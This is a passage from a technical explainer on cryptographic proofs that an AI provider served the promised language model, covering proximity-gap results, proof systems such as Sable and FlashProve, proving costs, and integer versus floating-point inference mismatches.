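The proximity gaps conjecture is false in its original form. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three versions, including those behind the tests DEEP-FRI and WHIR, and proposed slightly weaker replacements. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, an explanation for developers, lists three papers from 2025 that disprove the conjecture. One is by Ben-Sasson and colleagues, several of whom had proposed the conjecture.

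In *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) then found a simple counterexample for Reed–Solomon codes over the kind of points that Sable and many other systems use. They constructed pairs *f* and *g* for which surprisingly many combinations, though not all, are close to the code. The number of close combinations grows exponentially as the permitted share of errors approaches capacity.

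These results remove the justification for using so few checks, but they don't give a dishonest provider a ready-made way to forge a proof about a model. For the usual Reed–Solomon codes, mathematicians still don't know what happens between the proved range and the region just below capacity. The Ethereum Foundation has offered the million-dollar Proximity Prize for settling such questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) reviews what is known and includes estimates of concrete attacks, updated in July 2026.

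Stronger results exist for other codes. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proves optimal results for Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen points, and *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) covers a variant that bundles several values into each entry. But a system like Sable can't simply switch to random points, because its folding needs points in pairs of *x* and −*x*.

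Sable never relied on the conjecture. It combines 153 checks, based only on proved bounds, with a small computing puzzle. Song's tests use an even more conservative range, where at most one codeword can be close to the list. A provider whose system relied on the conjecture can return to the proved range by roughly doubling the number of checks. This makes the proofs bigger, but the weights and their commitment can stay the same.

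### Virtual machines for rules

Someone has to write equations for every rule a provider wants to prove. This is easy for the lender's formula but would be tedious for a spam filter that has hundreds of conditions and also searches text. A mistake in one range check could let the provider prove something false.

A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) saves most of this effort. Its designers write the equations once, for a simple processor. A programmer then writes the rule in an ordinary language, and a compiler turns it into instructions for that processor. The proof shows that the processor fetched the right instruction and computed the right result at every step, and that every memory read returned the last value written to that address.

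Jolt is one such machine, and it proves instructions with lookups. An instruction that combines two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many for one table, so Jolt splits the numbers with Lasso, as zkGPT does. For example, to find the bitwise AND of two numbers, it can look up a few bits at a time and join the results.

With a virtual machine, the lender could change its formula without designing a new proof. But the verifier usually identifies the program by a hash of its code, and an unsalted hash would reveal a cutoff written into the code. The lender should therefore publish the code and supply the cutoff as secret data with its own salted commitment. If the wording of the rule is also secret, the public program can be an interpreter that reads the whole rule from the committed data.

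Large neural networks are a poor fit for a simple virtual machine, which would have to prove at least one instruction for each multiplication. The Qwen2.5-32B example has about 3,500 times as many multiplications as matrix entries for sumcheck to process.

A provider could use both methods for different parts of one system. Splitting text into tokens is ordinary code with many branches, so the provider could prove that step with a virtual machine and the network with a sumcheck system. Both proofs would have to refer to the same committed list of tokens.

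### Recursion

ZK-DeepSeek merges its many proofs by *recursion*, which can also shrink a single large proof. The provider generates a short proof that the verifier's program accepts the large proof, and sends only the short one.

The amount of computation recursion needs depends on what the verifier's program has to do. To check one of Sable's proofs for 4,096 tokens, the program runs the core step of its hash function about 4.2 million times, down from 17.8 million before Solberg streamlined the program. Proving the equations for one such step takes 2.8 microseconds, or about 12 seconds for all of them. Committing to the values would take additional time, which Solberg has not measured. A hash function designed for finite fields would reduce the computation for recursion several times over, but cryptographers would have to trust that hash function as well. a16z crypto's *A technical FAQ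 on Lasso, Jolt, and recent advancements in SNARK design* explains that heavy hashing also made recursion difficult for Ligero and Brakedown, two older commitment schemes with very fast provers and large proofs.

The errors of all the layers add up. Sable's error limit is 2⁻¹⁰³, so with four more layers that have the same limit, the total error would be at most 5 × 2⁻¹⁰³, which is still below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

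In curve-based systems, a proof about numbers in one field consists of points whose coordinates lie in another field. This makes it slow for one proof to check another, because it has to imitate one field's arithmetic in the other. ZK-DeepSeek avoids this by using a pair of curves, nicknamed Tick and Tock. Each curve's coordinates lie in the field that the other curve's proofs use, so a Tock proof can check a Tick proof efficiently, and vice versa.

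A provider can also wrap a hash-based proof in one based on elliptic curves. The final proof is tiny, but someone with a quantum computer could forge it, and it needs a trusted setup if the outer proof uses KZG.

ZKTorch uses a cheaper relative of recursion called *accumulation*, which combines claims and leaves the expensive check until the end. Suppose two proofs depend on the claims 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20. In a simplified version, the provider first commits to the cross term 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 22. It then receives a random number, say 10, and combines the factors into 2 + 10 × 4 = 42 and 3 + 10 × 5 = 53. If both claims are true, then

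42 × 53 = 6 + 10 × 22 + 100 × 20,

and both sides are indeed 2,226. Had the provider claimed that 4 × 5 is 21, the right side would be 2,326. It could choose a false cross term to hide the error, but this would work for only one nonzero random number.

Curve commitments suit accumulation because anyone can add them without knowing their contents. ZKTorch builds on Mira, a scheme that adds proofs to a running total one at a time. Chen and colleagues changed Mira so that any two totals can be merged. Many processors can then work at once to combine a thousand proofs in ten rounds, which made proving up to six times as fast.

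The table compares the three families. Its middle column assumes a commitment based on elliptic curves, except for DeepProve's checking time.

| | Elliptic-curve systems (ZKML, EZKL, ZKTorch) | Sumcheck systems (zkCNN, zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve) | Hash-based systems (FlashProve, Sable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret setup | Needed for KZG, not for the inner product argument | Depends on the curve commitment | Not needed |
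| Main assumption | Discrete logarithms or related problems are hard | The same | The hash function is secure; some deployments also assume a proximity conjecture |
| Safe against quantum computers | No | No | Plausibly |
| Proof size | Often kilobytes | Under 200 kB for zkLLM | About 19 MB for FlashProve, 106–477 MiB for Sable |
| Checking time | Often milliseconds | 1–3.7 seconds for DeepProve | 17–21 seconds for FlashProve, 19–56 seconds for Sable |
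| Fit to rules | Very good when proofs must be tiny | Adequate, but a small rule gains little from sumcheck | Good, especially with a virtual machine |
| Fit to networks | Flexible, but slow for large models | Very good | Very good if the verifier can accept large proofs |

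## What does it cost to prove a large model?

In 2024, the proof system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a text of 2,048 tokens. In November 2026, Sable took 92.5 seconds for a text twice as long and a model two and a half times as large. Each used a single GPU. In the best systems of late 2026, proving a run still takes roughly 40 to 95 times as long as running the model, so a provider's bill depends mostly on how many answers it has to prove.

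Proving a large model takes time and a lot of memory. The provider also has to commit to the weights before proving starts, somebody has to store and send the proofs, and verifiers have to spend time checking them.

### Early proofs of language models

For several years, researchers tested their systems on GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. Chen and colleagues compared two general-purpose systems on the same machine: the older ZKML took 3,601 seconds to prove GPT-2, and their own ZKTorch took 599. Proving a model with billions of parameters was impractical. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a model's answers with less computation, reports that ZKTorch takes about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2.

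zkLLM was much faster because its designers wrote it for language models and GPUs. It proved the same seven-billion-parameter model in 388.3 seconds in a test for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). With the 13-billion-parameter model, it needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 for the proof.

*DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would then take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for the commitments. This is far too pessimistic because it multiplies both the proving time and the commitment time by 2,000. A provider commits to its weights only once, and it can prove all the tokens in one run after the answer is complete. However, zkLLM alone would not have proved a complete answer. Gailly and colleagues point out that it deals only with particular parts of the computation, such as softmax.

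zkGPT followed in 2025. It proved GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, with a proof of only about 101 kilobytes, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). That time is hard to interpret, because Solberg notes that zkGPT's designers don't state the number of tokens, and Gailly and colleagues describe the system as a partial implementation for a single token. When Sanjaya and colleagues ran it on their 192-core machine, a proof for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, while the same machine generated the response itself in 94.55 milliseconds. The proving overhead was therefore about 1,560. Their own method of splitting the proof into 12 parts would reduce the time to about 31 seconds, which is still more than 300 times as long as generating the response.

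*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving times for GPT-2 on a text of 16 tokens were 104 seconds for Small, 222 for Medium and 526 for Large. Large has about six times as many parameters as Small, so the time grew almost in proportion to the size of the model. But making the text eight times as long, from 4 tokens to 32, multiplied the time by only about 1.8. If the time grows linearly with the length of the text, each proof includes a fixed amount of time equal to that added by about 31 tokens. A provider can spread this fixed time over more tokens by proving a lot of text at once, and the fastest systems of 2026 all do so.

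In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. That was a fair summary of the systems published by then, but was out of date by November.

### The systems of 2026

DeepProve, which Gailly and colleagues released in the spring, proves complete answers at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. They report that this is 20 to 60 times as fast as the best earlier systems. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built proofs from reusable parts, one for each operation in a language model, and report smaller proofs that take less computation to check.

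*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handled a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-2-70B, by proving only a sample of the computation. It divides a run into 163 chunks, commits to the numbers at every boundary, and then proves five chunks, three of them chosen at random. Committing and proving took 1,259 seconds on ordinary processors, for a text of at most eight tokens. Computing the integer model took far longer because that program used only one processor thread. This step took 97.4% of the total time, which implies a total of about 13 hours.

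In August, a start-up called Attestable announced that it could prove 53 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 GPU. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the model was Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, the text had about 16,000 tokens, and the company labelled the benchmark "alpha". As of August 12, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the test, so nobody outside the company could analyse the soundness of its proofs. Infobae reported in November that the company was now giving a range of 53 to 77 tokens per second and had still not published its code.

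FlashProve, which Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, came out on November 2. In a test on Llama 4 Maverick, it used one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores to prove a batch of 24 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, in 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's summary of Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve is therefore more than 5,000 times faster, though some of the difference may come from hardware.

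By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows the text. This saves almost no time, because that token depends on everything before it, so the prover has to cover the model's computation for the whole text anyway. Ticong reports that checking every token of the reply did not measurably change the speed.

Solberg released Sable later in November. Sable took these times to prove Qwen2.5-32B on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000:

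| Text | Proving time | Price at $2.50 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 6.4 cents |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens in one proof | 253 seconds | 4.4 cents per text |
| One text of 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | 28 cents |

Each proof covers the whole answer, including the stopping rule and any random choices the model makes when sampling words. The content has almost no effect on proving time, with random tokens taking 92.5 seconds and a Wikipedia text 92.3. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge at this speed.

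Song's FlashProve-Next works with the provider's ordinary floating-point software, which is harder, and it is much slower. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which is about one fiftieth the size of Sable's model, took 450.2 seconds of GPU time.

### Speed per parameter

These results involve models and texts of very different sizes. To compare them, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens. For Sable's 4,096-token proof, this gives

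92.5 seconds ÷ (32.5 billion × 4,096) ≈ 0.69 picoseconds,

where a picosecond is a trillionth of a second. The zkGPT row below applies the same calculation to the test by Sanjaya and colleagues, which used processors and no GPU.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 0.124 billion | 64 | 147.7 s | 18,600 | Yes |
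| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 16.2 billion in use per token | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 0.48 | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 398 s | 0.75 | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.3 billion in use per token | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 6.27 | No |

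Attestable's 53 tokens per second would come to about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter for each token if its model uses all 31 billion parameters every time. Three separate teams would then have reported nearly the same speed within four months, which would make it less likely that any of them made a large measurement error.

Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM by this measure. Newer hardware explains part of the gap. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100, and they run at a higher clock speed. Dividing by 3.5 leaves a factor of 11 to 18, some of which comes from the clock speed and from Sable's lack of zero knowledge. But FlashProve hides the weights and is just as fast as Sable, so zero knowledge can't account for much. Its short texts help, because attention takes up little of the work at 1,024 tokens.

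Much of the remaining gain came from ordinary engineering. All the middle layers of a transformer have the same structure, so Sable records the GPU's sequence of operations for one layer and replays it for the others. This alone cut a 4,096-token proof from 133 to 106 seconds. Solberg calculated that the proof should take 38 seconds if the GPU always ran at its rated speed. Better programming could therefore make a short proof at most about two and a half times as fast on this GPU, and a proof for a 16,384-token text only about 1.6 times as fast. Further gains would need a better proof method, a simpler model or faster hardware.

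### Compared with what?

Solberg reports that Sable's proving overhead is 41 to 50 times, compared with running the same integer model on Solberg's own serving software. Compared with an 8-bit version of the model on SGLang, a widely used serving program, the overhead is about 90 times for a 4,096-token text. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead per GPU is about 72 times across all runs and 94 times under the heaviest load. The baseline for FlashProve is also a fast, commercial-style setup, the serving program vLLM running on eight H100s.

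All these comparisons involve many input tokens and few or no output tokens. A model can process a whole prompt in one pass, but it has to generate its answer one token at a time. On Solberg's GPU, SGLang processed 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds, then took about 0.6 seconds to generate 15 more. The prover already has the finished text, so it processes all the tokens together, in both prompt and answer.

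Proving a long answer can therefore take only about five times as long as generating it. Suppose a user sends a 4,096-token prompt and gets a 512-token answer. Based on Solberg's measurements, SGLang would take about 21 seconds if it were handling no other requests. Sable would need about 104 seconds for the proof at its usual rate.

But a commercial server usually handles many requests at once. With 32 such requests, SGLang finishes all of them in about 45 seconds, or 1.4 seconds per request, while the prover still needs about 104 seconds for each, which raises the overhead to about 74 times. The higher figure is better for planning a provider's budget, because the provider will try to keep its GPUs busy.

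### Why mixtures of experts are cheaper

Each layer of a *mixture of experts* contains many small networks, called experts. A router scores every expert for each token, and the layer uses only the experts with the highest scores. Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them, or 4%, for any one token.

The provider commits to all the experts but proves only the calculations of the experts each token used. It also has to prove that the router gave these experts the highest scores. Otherwise, the provider could send each token to any expert it chose. Solberg tested this by forging a proof in which a token went to an expert the router had not selected, and Sable's verifier rejected the proof.

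Two models from Alibaba show how much this saves. Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is almost as large, but it has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token, so each token uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters.

| Text | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| One text of 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 84.7 s |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 485.7 s | 181.9 s |
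| One text of 16,384 tokens | 668.7 s | 265.7 s |

The mixture uses about a tenth as many parameters per token, but for one text of 4,096 tokens it saves only 30% of the time. Adding experts doesn't reduce the computation for attention, and the proof still has to refer to the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights. The work of referring to that commitment stays nearly the same however much text a proof covers, so with four texts the mixture saves 63%.

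The advantage is large for FlashProve because each proof run covers 24 texts. It also means that "400 billion parameters" somewhat overstates the computation FlashProve proves, which is closer to that of a 16-billion-parameter model. If Maverick used all its weights for every token, the same speed per parameter would give about 4.4 tokens per second instead of 110. FlashProve works only with mixtures of experts, according to Infobae.

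### Memory

zkGPT needed 240.5 gigabytes of memory for 64 tokens of GPT-2 and 532.4 gigabytes for 256 tokens when Sanjaya and colleagues measured it. At that rate, a model of useful size would not have fit on any ordinary server.

Sable and FlashProve avoid this by handling one layer at a time. Sable uses 37 gibibytes of GPU memory and 101 gibibytes of host memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) for 4,096 tokens of a model more than 200 times as large as GPT-2. FlashProve needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a host with about 260 gigabytes according to Solberg, or 290 according to Help Net Security. A provider can easily rent such machines.

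Memory still limits the length of the text. A single text of 16,384 tokens uses 72 of the 96 gigabytes on Solberg's GPU, and Sable ran out of memory in trials with about 32,000 tokens. It also ran out with eight texts of 4,096 tokens, so the provider can't spread the fixed overhead over more texts. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is about 750 English words, including the prompt. Many chatbot conversations are longer than that, and an AI agent that reads documents or code can exceed it in its first step.

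### Proof size and checking

A text of 1,024 tokens takes up about four kilobytes. FlashProve's proof for it is 18.78 megabytes, more than 4,000 times as large. The verifier also downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once and reuses it for many proofs. Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B range from 134.8 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens to 345.7 mebibytes for 16,384.

Most of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens consists of the values that the verifier's spot checks reveal. The prover arranges its committed numbers in about 32,600 columns. Each of the 153 checks opens four positions in every column, and each value takes up four bytes, so the total is

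32,600 × 153 × 4 × 4 bytes ≈ 80 million bytes,

or 76 mebibytes. The number of columns matters more than the amount of data in them, so Solberg packed the same data into fewer, longer columns. Together with other changes, this reduced the proof from 360 mebibytes to its present size.

zkLLM's elliptic-curve proof for a seven-billion-parameter model is only 183 kilobytes. Sable could eventually produce short proofs too, through recursion. Solberg's cost model estimates that the first step would add about 10% to the proving time. Some of the necessary parts don't exist yet.

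Checking a proof takes little time compared with producing it. zkLLM's proof for the seven-billion-parameter model takes 2.36 seconds to check. FlashProve's verifier takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so a customer gains little from a bigger computer. Sable's verifier takes 19 to 40 seconds on one core for Qwen2.5-32B. Most of that is overhead from Python, and Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier would need only a few seconds.

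The customer also has to wait for the proof. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) explains that FlashProve generates its proofs separately, after the model has answered. This keeps the chatbot fast, but a customer may read and act on a falsified answer before the check fails. A batch of 24 takes 223 seconds, so the delay is nearly four minutes even if the prover starts immediately.

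### Committing to the weights

Before the first proof, the provider must compute the commitment from every weight. zkLLM took 986 seconds for 13 billion parameters. FlashProve took 2,324 seconds (39 minutes) for 400.7 billion, which is about 13 times as fast per parameter. One FlashProve commitment can be used for about 16 million requests. Spread over that many requests, the 39 minutes comes to about 0.15 milliseconds each, compared with about nine seconds for each proof. The commitment time matters only if the provider proves very few answers between updates.

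Connecting each proof to the commitment can take much longer than making the commitment. The simplest method is to rehash the weights inside every proof, as South and colleagues did for their small models. Sable stores each of Qwen2.5-32B's 32.5 billion weights in about one byte, and its hash function, BLAKE3, processes 64 bytes per step, so hashing them all would take about 508 million steps. In Solberg's measurements, proving one step took 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds, depending on how many steps the prover handled together. At that rate, rehashing would add 11 to 24 minutes to a proof that now takes 92.5 seconds.

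This is easy to overlook, because a benchmark that omits the check still looks like a proof of the model's computation. *Commit-and-prove* systems are designed to do the check efficiently. They take a commitment from outside the proof and show that it contains the same weights as the computation, without hashing all the weights again. Hidde Lycklama, Alexander Viand and co-authors developed Artemis, a commit-and-prove system for machine learning.

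Sable gets the same benefit from its polynomial commitment, which the provider opens at a few points, but the prover still has to process all the weights to open the commitment. In a proof for one text of 4,096 tokens, the weights make up 34 billion of the 117 billion committed values, or 29%. Their share falls to about 10% with four texts in one proof, and to 5% with one text of 16,384 tokens. This is one reason providers should combine short requests.

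### A million tokens a day

Suppose a small service processes a million tokens a day, counting both prompts and answers. FlashProve could prove all of them in about 2.5 hours on one H100. If every request fills the 1,024-token window, this produces 977 proofs totaling 18 gigabytes. For texts of 4,096 tokens, Sable would need 6.3 GPU-hours, costing about $16, or 4.3 GPU-hours and $11 if it combined them in groups of four.

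Now suppose that the service *writes* a million tokens a day, which is how people often describe a service's size. Proving takes much more computation in this case, because the proof of each answer has to cover its prompt too. If each answer is 256 tokens long and follows a 3,840-token prompt, the service writes about 3,900 answers a day. Each proof covers 4,096 tokens, so the prover has to process about 16 million tokens a day.

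The table shows what this would take with Sable if the provider proved each answer separately, and what it would take to prove a random 1% of them.

| Per day | All answers | 1% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 3,906 | 39 |
| GPU time | 100 hours | 1 hour |
| Price at $2.50 per GPU-hour | $251 | $2.50 |
| Total size of the proofs | 552 gigabytes | 5.5 gigabytes |
| Checking time on one processor core | 20 hours | 12 minutes |

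Proving everything would require more than four GPUs running day and night. Combining the answers in groups of four would reduce the GPU time to 69 hours. FlashProve can't handle prompts this long, but with prompts of 768 tokens, it could prove the same number of answers in about 10 hours on one H100.

Based on Solberg's measurements of SGLang, a busy server could read these prompts and write the answers in about one GPU-hour. Proving 1% of the answers therefore doubles the provider's GPU time. In general, the extra GPU time, as a fraction of the time spent running the service, is the proving overhead multiplied by the share of answers proved. Proving a 1% sample takes as much GPU time as running the whole service if the overhead is 100, and would take a tenth as much if the overhead were 10.

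Sampling works well against a provider that cheats often. If the provider used a cheaper model for one answer in ten, or about 390 answers, a 1% sample would have about a 2% chance (0.99³⁹⁰) of missing all of them. The auditor would have to choose the sample at random after the provider had sent the answers, and treat a missing proof as a failure. Otherwise, the provider could use the promised model only for the answers it expected to have to prove.

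But if the provider altered a single answer, the sample would miss it 99% of the time. Somebody who cares about one answer, such as a rejected applicant, should ask for a proof of that answer. With Sable, the proof would cost the provider 6.4 cents and take about a minute and a half.

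## Is the model that is proved the model that is served?

FlashProve and Sable prove what an integer model computes, but commercial services usually run the original model in floating-point arithmetic. The two versions can give different answers to the same question. When they do, an honest provider can't prove the answer its customer received, even though it used the approved weights.

A provider can address this by serving customers the integer model, accepting answers close to the integer model's, or proving the floating-point computation itself.

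### Why floating-point results vary

BF16, a format in which developers often store models, keeps eight binary digits of each number. Between 256 and 512 it can therefore represent only the even numbers. Suppose a GPU has to add 256, 1 and 1 in this format. If it starts with 256 + 1, the exact result of 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again. If the GPU starts with 1 + 1, it gets 2, and then 258:

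(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Floating-point addition is therefore not *associative*, meaning the result depends on how you group the numbers. GPUs usually add up long sums in FP32, a more precise format that keeps 24 binary digits, but grouping still changes the result of sums such as 16,777,216 + 1 + 1.

The grouping depends on how the GPU divides a sum among its processors. *DiFR* lists the choice of kernel (the program that carries out one operation on the GPU) and batching among the reasons an auditor can rarely reproduce a model's output bit for bit. Serving software processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the GPU splits its sums, so the same question can produce slightly different scores when the service is busy. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change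 can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different text, and Solberg points out that one changed token can change all the later ones.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that widely used serving software, including vLLM, gives identical output under identical conditions if it avoids certain operations whose order varies between runs. An auditor who has the weights and knows the hardware, software and batch size can therefore repeat the computation exactly. The verifier of a zero-knowledge proof can't do this because it doesn't have the weights.

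An integer model avoids the problem, but it rounds more coarsely than the original and at different points in the computation.

### How often the two versions disagree

FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model's choices. According to Ticong, each reply differed from the integer model's highest-scoring token in at least one position. The developers only scored these replies and didn't run full proofs on them. The mismatch isn't evidence that anyone substituted a model.

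Small differences at each position are enough to explain this. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model prefers a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia texts and 9.4% in another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of a mismatch, a 100-token reply would match throughout only about once in 1,100 attempts. A model's own replies are more predictable to it than Wikipedia text, so the real chance of a full match is probably higher, but long replies will still rarely match.

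Solberg measured how much accuracy Sable's integer models lose. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each position, so lower is better. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The table includes FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point compression, for comparison.

| Model and version | Perplexity | Same top token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
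|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 5.151 | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, FP8 | 5.186 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, integer | 5.580 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 7.444 | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, FP8 | 7.480 | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, integer | 7.933 | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 8.455 | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, FP8 | 8.484 | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
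| Qwen3-30B-A3B, integer | 8.618 | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity than the original and prefers a different token at 13.7% of positions. These differences mostly cancel out in accuracy. The original predicts the actual next token in the Wikipedia text 62.0% of the time, and the integer version 60.4%. All three integer models lose less than two points on both benchmarks, a loss many customers wouldn't notice.

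Part of the loss arises because Sable rounds the queries and keys, the numbers from which a model computes its attention scores, to eight bits. With 12 bits, the gap in perplexity for Qwen2.5-32B would shrink by 37%, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 1.3 times as long for a text of 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for one of 16,384. Solberg also found a better way to divide the available precision between queries and keys, which removed 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 53% for Qwen3-30B-A3B without slowing the proofs.

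Average scores can hide changes in how a model behaves. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B usually answered directly and began only 92 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty, step-by-step style ("Okay, let's see..."). The integer version began 527 that way. Those answers were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for its direct answers, which explains most of its loss on the benchmark. Nobody had changed the instructions or retrained the model, so rounding alone can change how a model responds. An evaluator who wants safety tests to apply to a proved service should therefore run them on the integer version.

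### Serving the integer model

If the provider serves the integer model, the proof covers exactly what the customer receives. Solberg wrote software to serve this model and checked, token by token, that it computes the same function as the proof. The software can use a GPU's fast floating-point circuits for some of the integer arithmetic. FP32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so nothing is rounded as long as every partial sum stays below that limit.

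Solberg compared this software with SGLang on one GPU, using prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 512. "Writing speed" in the table excludes the time spent reading the prompts, while "overall speed" includes it.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Writing speed, one request | Writing speed, 32 requests | Time to first token, 32 requests | Overall speed, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 27.5 tokens/s | 428.5 tokens/s | 38.8 s | 212.9 tokens/s |
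| FP8 | 25.3 tokens/s | 542.0 tokens/s | 14.6 s | 365.7 tokens/s |
| BF16 | 21.0 tokens/s | 269.7 tokens/s | 23.2 s | 195.5 tokens/s |

With one request, the integer model generates text slightly faster than FP8. With 32 requests, it generates text at 79% of FP8's speed but takes much longer to process the prompts, so a provider that now uses FP8 would need about 1.7 times as many GPUs for the same work. A provider that now uses BF16 would not need more GPUs, but BF16 was slow here partly because its larger weights left room for only about 19 requests at a time.

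The mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was slower, generating 5 tokens per second for a single request, compared with 26.6 for Qwen3-32B. Solberg's software runs the experts with a method designed for the prover, which is inefficient when handling one token at a time. Better programming could probably fix this.

Sable's integer function is also undefined for any input that makes an intermediate value too large for its allotted range, and the honest prover has to stop when this happens. Solberg tested 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 deliberately strange sequences, such as one token repeated 4,096 times, and found no such input. Somebody who knows the weights could still search for one.

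The biggest obstacle may be commercial. A provider would have to give every customer the slightly less accurate integer model for the benefit of the few who check proofs. It could offer that model as a separate option, but then the public would learn nothing from the proofs about the version everyone else uses.

### Accepting answers that are close enough

The provider can instead keep serving the floating-point model and have the proof accept any token that the integer model scores nearly as high as its highest-scoring token. FlashProve has a similar optional policy, which checks every token of a stored reply against a looser criterion. Ticong notes that acceptance then depends on the configured limits and doesn't establish how the text was generated.

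Suppose the integer model gives "approve" a score of 9.1, "refuse" 8.9 and every other token less than 6. A policy that allows a difference of 0.5 accepts both "approve" and "refuse". This is reasonable if rounding could have reversed their order, but it also lets the provider choose. If a reply has 20 positions with two acceptable tokens each, the provider can choose among up to 2²⁰, or about a million, replies. It could pick the one that suits it best, or use its choices to encode a hidden message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists hidden messages among the attacks a covert adversary could carry out when auditors accept approximate matches.

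A loose policy also makes it harder to detect a cheaper model. In Solberg's tests, the FP8 version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original at 95.5% of positions, while Sable's integer version agreed at 86.3%. A policy loose enough to accept the original's replies would probably accept the FP8 version's too, so a provider could advertise BF16, serve FP8 and pass. Such a policy might still exclude a much smaller model, which is enough for some customers.

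### Checking the floating-point computation itself

FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, checks the values the serving software recorded as it ran, so it doesn't need an integer model. The prover commits to the recorded inputs and outputs of each block of computation, such as a matrix product. A hash then selects some blocks at random, and the prover shows that each selected block's output is correct to within rounding error.

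Each check starts from the inputs that the software actually used, so small errors don't accumulate from one block to the next. Song first tried checking only the values at the boundaries between layers, but the permitted error grew to tens of times the true error as it passed through several matrix products. FlashProve-Next therefore records the inputs of every matrix product, which is about seven times as many values.

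The permitted error has to depend on the numbers being added. Suppose a block adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1. BF16 can shift a number by up to about one part in 256, so if both numbers are shifted, the result could be off by up to (1,000 + 999)/256, or about 7.8. A fixed tolerance of 1% would reject such a result even from an honest provider. If the block adds 1,000 and 999 instead, the error is still at most about 7.8, but a 1% tolerance would allow about 20. Song's proof calculates the limit from the sum of the absolute values, which is 1,999 in both cases. This requires the provider to commit to the absolute values of its weights as well.

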